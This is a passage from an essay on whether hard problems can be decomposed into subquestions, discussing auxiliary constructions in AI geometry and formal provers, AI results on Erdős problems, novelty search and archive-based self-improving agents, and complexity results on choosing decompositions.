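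Aryal made the same measurements on 96 projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics. Intermediate claims appeared in 47 per cent of these proofs, and 40 per cent of the proofs were longer with their claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. The programs could evidently state subgoals easily, but many of the subgoals didn't shorten the proof. A claim that appears once may still have helped the program find the rest of the argument. Aryal's method also counts only exact repetitions, so it misses the savings from a general lemma that a proof applies to different cases, which is how J(x) saves work.

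Once somebody has named a lemma, it becomes an ordinary self-contained subquestion. Someone can show that J(x) implies J(x + 1) without having heard of N or the theorem about it. In the pigeonhole proof, a worker with 15 minutes could check one of the cases for q from a short note containing the definition and the original conditions. But nobody can hand out that task until someone has thought of q.

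## How programs find auxiliary constructions and lemmas

Computer programs can now find some of these missing objects. The clearest cases come from geometry, where a proof often depends on an auxiliary construction, an object such as a point or line that the theorem does not mention.

Suppose triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and you have to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The usual way to show that two angles are equal is to compare two triangles, but this figure contains only one. If you add the midpoint D of BC and draw AD, you have two, ABD and ACD. They are congruent because AB = AC, BD = CD and they share the side AD, so the angles at B and C are equal.

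Whether a proof needs an extra point depends on the rules available. A proof that goes back to Pappus of Alexandria compares triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB, without using D. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle between them is the same, so the angles at B and C are equal. A program that could treat the mirror image as a second triangle would not need a construction here.

### AlphaGeometry

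*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program, with a simple problem that needs the midpoint D. The program's symbolic engine applies a fixed list of "if X, then Y" rules to the points in the figure until nothing new follows. It also writes equal angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, since a + c equals both 2b and 2d. The whole process usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes and involves no guessing.

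If the engine runs out of new facts before it reaches the theorem, a small language model proposes one construction, such as the midpoint of BC. The engine then starts again with the enlarged figure, and the cycle repeats until the proof is complete or the program reaches a limit. There are infinitely many points to choose from, so the program keeps only the 512 most promising sets of constructions at each stage and tries 32 ways to extend each one.

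The language model had to learn which points are worth adding, but very few geometry proofs existed in a form it could learn from. Trinh and colleagues therefore produced their own in four steps:

1. Generate a random figure.
2. Run the engine to derive every fact it can about the figure.
3. Pick one of these facts and trace its derivation back to the smallest set of points and steps that prove it.
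4. If the proof uses points that the fact itself does not need, move them out of the problem statement and into the proof, as constructions.

In one example, the engine derives that line HA is perpendicular to line BC. The proof uses points D and E, but neither is needed to define the two lines. The training example therefore states the problem without D and E and shows the model a proof that introduces them. This procedure starts with surplus points and identifies which theorems they help to prove. That is much easier than guessing which points are missing, as a person who starts from a theorem has to do.

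Trinh and colleagues used 100,000 processors for three days to produce 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included constructions. They trained the model on all of them and then again on the proofs with constructions. They tested it on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and found none of them in the training data.

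| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, constructions from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first stage of training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second stage of training | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that gold medallists would have solved 25.9 of these problems on average. AlphaGeometry solved 25, including 11 that it owed to the language model's constructions. The first stage of the model's training consists mostly of proofs without constructions, yet AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems when that stage was left out. Trinh and colleagues conclude that choosing a good point depends partly on knowing what the engine can do with it.

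Wu's method, from the 1970s, adds no points to the figure. It turns the figure into polynomial equations and solves the problem by algebra. As with the chessboard and the dominoes, a different problem space makes the difficult step unnecessary. The method produces no proof that a person could easily read, but combined with AlphaGeometry's engine it solves 21 of the 30 problems.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes improvements to every part of the program. AlphaGeometry 2 solves 42 of the 50 problems made from all the Olympiad's geometry questions between 2000 and 2024. The first version solves 27, and the new engine alone solves 16. When the program used only the model's best guess at each step, it solved 2 of the 26 problems that need constructions. With 32 varied guesses, it solved 9. The rest required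 a large search made up of several differently configured searches running in parallel. After each failed attempt, the program saved any new facts about the original figure for the other searches to use.

Some of the constructions surprised the experts on the team. One problem from the 2009 shortlist starts with triangle ABC and its incentre I (the centre of the circle that touches all three sides). The task is to prove that ABC is equilateral if the incentres of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB form an equilateral triangle. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions by calculation, contradiction or inequalities. AlphaGeometry 2 added thirteen points, nine of them centres of circles through three existing points, and finished the proof by comparing angles and ratios.

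### Random points

A much simpler method can match many of AlphaGeometry's results, so such proofs may be weaker evidence of insight than they look. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with random choice. Their program applies random constructions to random parts of the figure, runs the engine, and starts again with different points if that fails. It solved 25 of the 30 Olympiad problems, while their engine without constructions solved 15. They credit AlphaGeometry with 24 because they found an error in one of its published proofs.

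A rough count suggests that random guessing can find a single useful point but will usually miss a particular combination of points. Ten points with no three on a line have 45 midpoints. Dropping a perpendicular from one point to the line through two others gives 360 more candidates, reflecting one point in another gives 90, and the lines through pairs of points cross at up to 630 new places, for a total of up to 1,125. In their main experiment on these problems, Duan and colleagues allowed 4,096 attempts with six rounds of added points. If all 1,125 candidates were equally likely, any given point would come up about 22 times over those 4,096 attempts. A particular pair would appear together in about one in ten such sets of attempts, and a particular set of three in about one in 3,000.

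These odds are too pessimistic when several constructions would work. For example, *Euclid-Omni* (2026) presents problems that its program solves by adding different points from the ones AlphaGeometry adds, and sometimes fewer.

Duan and colleagues then made the guesses less random. Their improved program calculates the coordinates of the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It chooses mainly points like these, plus some random ones. This raised the score to 28 of 30, still without a neural network.

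The 30 problems are fairly easy for their kind, so Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics app had rated for difficulty.

| Difficulty (1 to 7) | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | Random points, 8,192 attempts | Coincidences, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73% | 79% | 80% | 93% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39% | 55% | 62% | 83% |
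| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18% | 18% | 25% | 51% |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 5% | 5% | 7% | 16% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

The comparison with AlphaGeometry reflects differences in speed and search size as well as constructions. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times as fast, and they gave AlphaGeometry a smaller search than its developers had used. The comparison between random points and coincidences better isolates the effect of the constructions because both use the same engine. On the easiest problems, random guessing does nearly as well as the coincidence rule. On problems rated 4 to 5, the rule doubles the number solved, whereas quadrupling the random attempts raises it only from 13 to 18.

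This weakens the argument that a useful construction must come from insight into the particular problem. The coincidence rule applies to every figure and can be written as a short list. But it mostly fails on the hardest problems, and all these programs choose from a fixed set of prewritten constructions, such as midpoints, reflections and intersections. They can combine these in unexpected ways but cannot add new kinds. AlphaGeometry 2 tried and failed to solve two Olympiad problems that call for techniques its engine lacks, such as inversion, which turns a figure inside out through a circle. Chervonyi and colleagues think it could solve them without these techniques in principle, but only with longer proofs and more added points.

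### Lemmas in formal provers

A lemma can be any statement that the prover's language can express, but the language still sets limits. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs for the checker Lean. At the 2024 Olympiad, its developers left the pure geometry problem to AlphaGeometry 2. Lean's library lacked so much basic geometry, including incircles, that they could not state many pure geometry problems in it.

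Some provers build their proofs around lemmas. *Seed-Prover* (2025) presents a program from ByteDance that states and proves each lemma separately. The developers can then see how far a proof has got, work on each lemma independently and combine lemmas from different attempts. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a program that also uses ordinary-language reasoning to split a problem into simpler ones, but builds the formal proof one step at a time. Both programs reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

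Other programs get subquestions from their own mistakes. *MechMath* (2026) describes a method that starts with a draft of the whole proof. When Lean finds errors, the program replaces each faulty passage with "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. It then proves each missing piece separately and puts the result back into the draft. This is a routine version of what Lakatos's students do when they find the step where a proof fails, except that the program repairs the step instead of forming a new concept from it.

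The placeholder also lets a prover test a decomposition before anyone has answered the subquestions. It can leave a lemma unproved, check that the theorem follows from it, and then try to prove the lemma. So in formal mathematics somebody can know that an answer will fit without knowing much about the rest of the solution, which weakens premise 2. But the test doesn't show whether the lemma is true or any easier to prove than the theorem, since the theorem would pass if it were used as its own lemma.

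*Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) reproduces a prompt with instructions to break the problem into lemmas, avoid redundant ones, and make the final step that combines them as trivial as possible. The prompt gives no advice on how to find a good lemma, so the language model has to rely on what it has learned from earlier mathematics.

Competition problems may suit this approach unusually well. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) notes that they are designed to be solvable without having read particular research papers, whereas major advances usually depend on combining ideas from many papers. In December 2025, the paper reported that its program could not yet make contributions comparable to those of human experts.

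### Inventing concepts and keeping them

A program that starts from scratch on every problem has to keep finding the same lemmas. *VALG* (2026) cites two provers, LEGO-Prover and DreamProver, that build libraries of verified lemmas and reuse them on later problems. The idea of a program that accumulates its own concepts is much older than these provers.

In 1976 Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for changing and combining them. The rules also scored how interesting each new concept was, and AM worked next on whatever scored highest. It arrived at counting numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. AM had no particular theorem to prove, so its task was closer to problem finding than AlphaGeometry's is.

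Critics doubted how much of this AM had done by itself. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna pointed out discrepancies between Lenat's account and the program, which made it hard to tell what the rules alone could achieve. Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in the same year that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. Small changes to a short Lisp program often produce another meaningful piece of mathematics, so Lenat had in effect given AM a problem space in which elementary number theory was only a few steps away. As the concepts became longer, such changes more often produced nonsense, and AM largely stopped making discoveries.

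DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, writes short programs to solve a set of tasks, looks for pieces that the solutions have in common, and adds the most useful pieces to its language as new commands. On tasks with lists of numbers, it learned a command for finding the largest number, used that to build one for the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. A sorting program is long in the original language but short enough in the enlarged one for a search to find.

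These concepts are new in the sense that nobody had included them in the list of options. They are also useful beyond the problem that produced them, as the definition of J was in the proofs about large numbers. DreamCoder can find the short sorting program without first having the long one, but only if it is given easier tasks that happen to use the right pieces, and people chose those tasks. On a research problem, somebody would first have to work out which easier problems lead towards it.

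### Open problems

Language models have since been applied to mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that explores several approaches in parallel and repeatedly reviews its work. In a blind test by the research organisation Epoch AI, it solved 23 of 48 very hard problems with known answers, or 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on. The test compared the whole system with the bare model, so it did not isolate the effect of the parallel approaches. Better models can also close the gap without such a system. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on a corrected version of the same benchmark.

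The problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised have become a common test of AI in research mathematics. Many of the first ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, for at most $300 and within 72 hours.

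GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and other settings raised Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra resolved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, and its solutions to each included three distinct arguments. But it completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without resolving any of them.

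One of the five solutions is short enough to show what a new auxiliary construction can do. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 states that if a graph has n vertices, with n at least k, and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges, then it contains every tree with k vertices.

Astra's proof looks at every possible order v₁, …, vₙ of the vertices. In each order, it counts the later vertices vⱼ that share an edge with v₁. If the graph has m edges, the total over all orders is 2m(n − 1)!. Now take any tree T with k vertices, and let C(T) be the number of these cases in which the vertices from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T rooted at v₁. An argument by induction shows that

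2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!

If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero, and dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. So any graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain T.

Neither orders of the vertices nor C(T) appears in the conjecture. Counting over all orders is a standard technique in this field, so a mathematician would already know it as an option. C(T) was defined for this proof, and it makes the induction possible because the inequality also holds for graphs that do contain T. Astra found the proof in one of three attempts, for $363.

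The other solutions are harder to classify. Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931, was about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He thought the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by using a sequence of matrices to construct sets with smaller numbers. Bloom, who maintains the website that collects Erdős's problems, later recast the argument in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural. A person therefore supplied the concept that made the proof easier to understand, after the program had found the proof without it.

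Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a problem can stay open for decades and still be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to judge what is new. They rate Astra's proof of a conjecture about bipartite graphs as the most difficult of the five, and mathematicians have not yet established how it relates to earlier work. Using a distant field can also matter as much as inventing a concept. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 on an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems.

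The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a large collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Most of the 17 solutions fall outside the fixed budget, so they show that the problems can be solved but not how often a comparable attempt would succeed.

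These results are evidence that programs can find the missing parts of a hard proof. They are weaker evidence about what short-lived workers can do, because a single attempt could last 72 hours and the agent kept a memory throughout. The agent could also delegate work to subagents, but on another set of open conjectures, an agent with delegation and memory did no better than a basic one. In every case, a person had already stated the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

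## When measured progress points away from the goal

Someone looking for a missing lemma cannot follow up every idea, so she needs some sign of which ones are getting her closer. One obvious sign is how closely the current state resembles the goal. This works for solving 7X + 3 = 2X + 18, where each step removes an unwanted term. On other problems, a step that increases the resemblance can lead away from the goal.

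Suppose you are in a maze and the exit is ten metres to the north. One corridor runs north but ends at a wall one metre short of the exit. The only way out starts by going twenty metres south. If you measure progress by straight-line distance to the exit, the corridor seems better, because it brings you within one metre while the real route first takes you thirty metres away. Straight-line distance is a deceptive objective here, meaning a measure of progress that leads you away from the states that lead to the goal when you try to improve it. The far end of the southern passage is a stepping stone, an intermediate result from which you can reach the goal, whether or not it resembles the goal.

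The distance left to walk would be a perfect guide because it falls with every correct step, but you can't calculate it unless you already know the route. People attempting the nine-dot puzzle rely on a misleading measure when they judge each line by how many dots it covers.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed to stop measuring progress towards the goal and to reward any behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced. Their algorithm, novelty search, is a form of artificial evolution and repeats four steps:

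1. Run each candidate in the population and describe what it does by a vector, or list of numbers.
2. Score the candidate by the average distance from its vector to those of its k nearest neighbours, among both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Produce the next candidates by varying the highest scorers.

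If μ₁, …, μ_k are the nearest neighbours of candidate x, its score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

Suppose earlier robots finished at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k is 2. A robot that finishes at (1, 1) is one unit from each of its two nearest neighbours and scores 1. A robot that finishes at (5, 0) is 4 and 5 units from its two and scores 4.5, so its variations are more likely to make up the next generation. The program checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but uses the result only to end the search.

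In the maze experiments, the candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot. The vector was the robot's final position, and k was 15. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary program with scores based on how close the robot finished to the exit, and again with random scores. On a moderately deceptive maze, both novelty search and the goal-driven version succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials (18,274 on average, against 56,334). On a harder maze, where the robot first had to move well away from the exit, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The goal-driven version succeeded in only three, no better than the version with random scores, which succeeded in four.

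The second task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Scoring by distance rewards a robot that falls far forward, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, and once it has found several, one of the few new things left to do is stay upright for longer. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the goal-driven version. Novelty search's best walker covered 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the goal-driven version's best.

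### Which differences count

Someone still has to choose how novelty search describes behaviour, and that choice can determine whether the search works. Lehman and Stanley tested this by describing each robot only by its distance from the exit. Two robots at opposite ends of the maze then look identical if they finish equally far from the exit, so the search may discard the one on the right route. The search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39.

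The amount of detail mattered much less. Recording the robot's position 200 times during each trial, which gives a vector of 400 numbers, made no significant difference. Even recording only which quarter of the maze the robot finished in was usually enough. So a description can be crude or very detailed as long as it distinguishes stepping stones from dead ends. Final position is an easy choice for a maze, but it is far harder to say which features of a half-finished proof or design should count as differences.

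Novelty search also needs limits on the possible behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, a robot could always do something new by wandering in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the goal-driven version's 2. Mathematics is also unbounded, so a program that got credit for every new theorem could prove 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on for ever.

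Some of the successes also used a goal. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with another algorithm, and Lehman and Stanley report that novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with distance from the exit found more exact ones. They suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and a conventional objective to refine it, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

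### Breeding pictures

People can often tell an interesting novelty from a trivial one without a goal in mind. The website Picbreeder relied on this ability. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, explains that users evolved images on the site and could continue from images that others had published. A user picked the images she liked from a set of 15, and the program replaced the set with variations on her choices. After seven years the site had almost 10,000 images from over 1,000 users, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

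One well-known image, the Skull, took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose them were not trying to make a skull.

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tested whether the program could find such images again when they were set as targets. The experiment used six images from the site as targets and replaced the human user with a score for how closely the pixels matched the target. Each image had 20 runs, with 150 candidates per generation for up to 30,000 generations.

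| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Connections in the original | Connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 (average) |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 (average) |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | – |

Users reached the Skull after about 1,110 candidates (74 generations of 15). Each automated run could try 4.5 million, and none produced a close match. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a program that selects for resemblance eliminates them. Woolley and Stanley point out that a better way of comparing images would make the problem worse, because it would eliminate those ancestors more reliably.

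The successful runs also produced clumsier networks. Each network draws a picture by taking a point's coordinates and returning its brightness, and the connections in the table are the links within it. A symmetrical function early in the network makes the whole picture symmetrical. The goal-driven runs instead added small pieces of network that each made part of the picture match, and they ended up with between 1.5 and 4.7 times as many connections as the originals. A future search that started from these networks would have less regularity to build on.

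The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the program had to reproduce the Skull, while Picbreeder's users would have been just as happy with a car or a butterfly. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to deliberately evolve the Skull again from scratch. So the experiment is good evidence that resemblance to the target is a bad way to choose intermediate images, but it does not show that searching without a goal would find any particular target. A mathematician who has to prove a given theorem has a fixed target, as the program did.

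### Ambitious goals

Lehman and Stanley generalize from such results in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps to identify the steps that lead to it. They also point out that biological evolution, and the development of technology, mathematics and art as a whole, have produced great discoveries without a single fixed goal.

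Part of this is true by definition. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary program would not reach the objective in a reasonable time. On that definition, any problem that is hard enough for such programs is deceptive, even if its score stays flat and never points the wrong way. Under the narrower definition used for the maze, a problem can be hard without being deceptive. For example, a proof checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs gives no information about which lemma to try, so it can't mislead anyone about that choice.

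The historical argument is also weaker than it sounds. Individual mathematicians have goals, even if mathematics as a whole has no fixed one. Krebs was trying to find out how the liver makes urea when he noticed the effect of ornithine. His goal gave him no reason to expect ornithine to be important, but he needed that goal to recognise the effect as a stepping stone.

A weaker version of the thesis survives these objections: a score for closeness to a distant goal can be much less reliable than a test of whether the goal has been reached. If so, a searcher should not discard everything that scores badly, but may still make some use of the score.

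### Keeping varied solutions

Several methods do this by letting candidates compete only with others of the same kind. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate in each. For walking robots, the cells might be combinations of body height and stride length. A tall robot with a short stride then has to beat only other tall robots with short strides, even if low robots walk further, so one early success can't drive out everything else. The program repeatedly picks a stored candidate, varies it, and puts the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the new candidate scores better on the goal than the one already there.

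Go-Explore, from Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues in 2019, applies a similar idea to video games in which points are rare. The program stores each distinct situation it reaches and how it got there. It then picks one and returns to it before trying new actions. In the maze, it would store both the dead end and the southern passage, so it could return to the passage after the dead end proved useless.

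These methods still need people to define the cells, so, like novelty search, they depend on a good description of behaviour. They also take more computation than following a single candidate, because most of the candidates they store never contribute to a solution.

### Archives in recent systems

Some systems now combine such archives with language models that write the new candidates. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to modify programs, scores the results automatically, and stores them in a database inspired partly by MAP-Elites. Later modifications start from these stored programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system of the same type, but has to rely on AlphaEvolve's published figures for comparison because AlphaEvolve is closed-source.

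An archive's contribution is easier to judge in experiments that remove it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to improve its own code. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. At each step, an agent from the archive changes its own tools or way of working, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The system adds every version that can still edit code to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

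The choice of which agent to modify combines measured progress with variety. If an agent solves a fraction α of the tasks and already has n working offspring, the system picks it with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. One that solves 40 per cent and has no offspring gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being picked.

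Zhang and colleagues ran 80 steps of this process on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and compared the full system with three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

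The version without an archive barely improved, but it is an unusually weak comparison because it continues from its latest agent even after a harmful change, which an ordinary goal-driven search would reject. The version that always modifies the highest scorer is a better test of stepping stones. It still improved a great deal, but the full system beat it by 10 points on one set of tasks and 8 on the other. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the difference is probably not just luck. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent also include two that scored lower than their parents, and always modifying the highest scorer would have skipped both.

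A full run on SWE-bench with the archive cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 without it. The agents that made the changes used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a stronger model that made fewer harmful changes might need an archive less.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the system so that agents could also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. They ran each version five times on two tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing the reward function that trains a four-legged robot. The median score on the paper task was 0.710 with the archive and 0.0 when each new agent replaced the last. On the robot task, the medians were 0.372 and 0.116.

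The zero exaggerates the difference. The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning the format. At least one of the five runs without an archive did much better than zero. An archive is also not enough on its own. On a test where the robot had to raise its body as high as possible, Zhang and colleagues found that agents from the extended system nearly always got it to jump. An adapted version of the earlier system also kept an archive, but it often produced agents that only got the robot to stand tall.

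Other researchers have changed how such systems choose what to build on. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by a measure of their whole line of descent. There is some disagreement about whether such elaborate searches are worthwhile, and a paper from February 2026 is titled *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*.

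### Choosing subquestions by resemblance

In decomposition, the danger is that workers judge a subquestion by how much it resembles the question above it. Suppose they need to prove I(65,536), given that I(0) is true and I(x) implies I(x + 1). A worker choosing between proposed subquestions might well prefer "is I(32,768) true?", because it is about the same property and seems to get halfway. But proving it one step at a time takes 32,768 steps, and another 32,768 would remain. The subquestion "Does J(x) imply J(x + 1)?" leads to a proof with only a few dozen steps, even though the property J does not appear in the theorem.

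Working down from the original question, as a tree usually does, therefore looks risky for exploratory search. Each worker receives a question derived from the original one, and anything that doesn't visibly serve that question is likely to be dropped. An archive can instead grow from what it already contains. A worker makes something new and worthwhile from an existing entry and adds it to the archive, without needing to know the final goal. The users who selected the Skull's ancestors worked this way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes the next improvement is given one agent's code and its record on a failed task, but no information about which later agents might build on the change.

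This partly answers premise 4 of the objection, that workers with little time and context cannot supply the missing structure by answering further subquestions. They might supply some of it by adding to a shared collection, which somebody who knows the goal could search for useful entries. In formal mathematics, a program can help by checking whether the theorem follows from a stored lemma. Adding to a collection is not strictly decomposition, because nobody requests the entries as parts of an answer.

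The reply depends on two conditions that these experiments met unusually well. Something has to keep the collection from filling up with trivial novelties. Picbreeder relied on its users' taste for this, and the coding agents were filtered by their scores on a set of programming tasks. The entries also have to be easy to assess. A user can judge a picture at a glance, and a coding agent comes with a score and a program that the next worker can run. A half-finished research idea usually has neither a score nor a program to run, and a worker with 15 minutes could spend all of that time finding out what the idea is good for.

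## Is choosing the decomposition as hard as the task?

Finding a subquestion takes effort, whether a worker derives it from the question above it or picks it from a shared collection. Critics of decomposition think it takes as much effort as the task itself, while Christiano and colleagues hold that it takes strictly less. Who is right depends on whether the worker needs the best decomposition, one good enough to save some effort, or one she can reuse on many tasks.

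### What a midpoint is worth

If every state offers ten moves and the goal is ten moves away, a correct halfway state cuts the search from 10¹⁰ paths to 2 × 10⁵. The solver can therefore try

10¹⁰ / (2 × 10⁵) = 50,000

candidate midpoints in full before she has done as much work as in the undivided search.

Up to 100,000 states lie five moves from the start. If only one of them is a correct midpoint and she tries them in random order, she will need about 50,000 attempts on average, so she gains nothing. If a rule of thumb narrows the list to 1,000 candidates that include the right one, she searches at most 2 × 10⁸ paths, a fiftieth of the original number, even though 999 of the candidates are wrong.

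She can sometimes find a midpoint without guessing. If she knows exactly what the goal state looks like and can run the moves backwards, she can search five moves forward from the start and five back from the goal, and look for a state that both searches reach. With ten possible moves at each step in either direction, this again takes about 2 × 10⁵ paths. Lemmas are midpoints too, but this method rarely helps her find one, because working backwards from a theorem could lead to any statement.

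There is a limit to how cheap the choice can be. Let T be the least work with which any method can solve tasks of a certain kind, C the work of choosing the parts, and P the work of solving the parts and combining the answers. Choosing the parts and then solving them is one way to do the task, so C + P is at least T, and therefore

C ≥ T − P

If no method could solve the example by searching fewer than 10¹⁰ paths, finding the midpoint would have to take at least 99.998 per cent of the work. A decomposition that makes a hard task almost trivial must be hard to find. Saving a tenth of the work is enough for amplification, and a decomposition that does this need not be hard to find, although it leaves most of the difficulty in the parts.

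### Finding the best decomposition

Computer scientists have proved several results about finding the best decomposition, most of them discouraging. The usual result is that a problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, making P equal to NP.

One of these results is about satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to "true" or "false". A standard method called DPLL picks a variable x and splits the question into two subquestions: can the formula be true if x is false, and can it be true if x is true? If either answer is yes, the formula is satisfiable. Any variable gives a correct decomposition, but some lead to much smaller search trees than others. Liberatore (2000), in *On the complexity of choosing the branching literal in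 DPLL*, proved that making the best choice is NP-hard and at least as hard as showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Choosing the best first subquestion is therefore at least as hard as answering the original question, and probably harder.

Liberatore (2002), in *Complexity Results on DPLL and Resolution*, strengthened this result and included facts about combining formulas that help explain it. Suppose you want to know whether a formula F is satisfiable, and you join it to an unsatisfiable formula H that shares no variables with F and needs a longer search than F ever could. If F is unsatisfiable, the shortest search refutes F and ignores H, so it starts with a variable from F. If F is satisfiable, the contradiction can only come from H, so the shortest search starts with a variable from H. Anyone who always knew the best first variable could therefore tell whether F was satisfiable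 without searching.

Another result concerns a version of twenty questions in which you identify one of n objects. You could halve the possibilities each time if you could ask anything, but here you have to choose from a fixed list of tests, as a doctor does. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the tree of tests with the lowest average number of tests is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check). This is true even if every test shows only whether the object is a particular one or belongs to a particular group of three. The best tree would use groups of three that don't overlap, and deciding whether such groups can cover all the objects is already NP-complete. Identifying the object is easy by comparison, because you could run every test.

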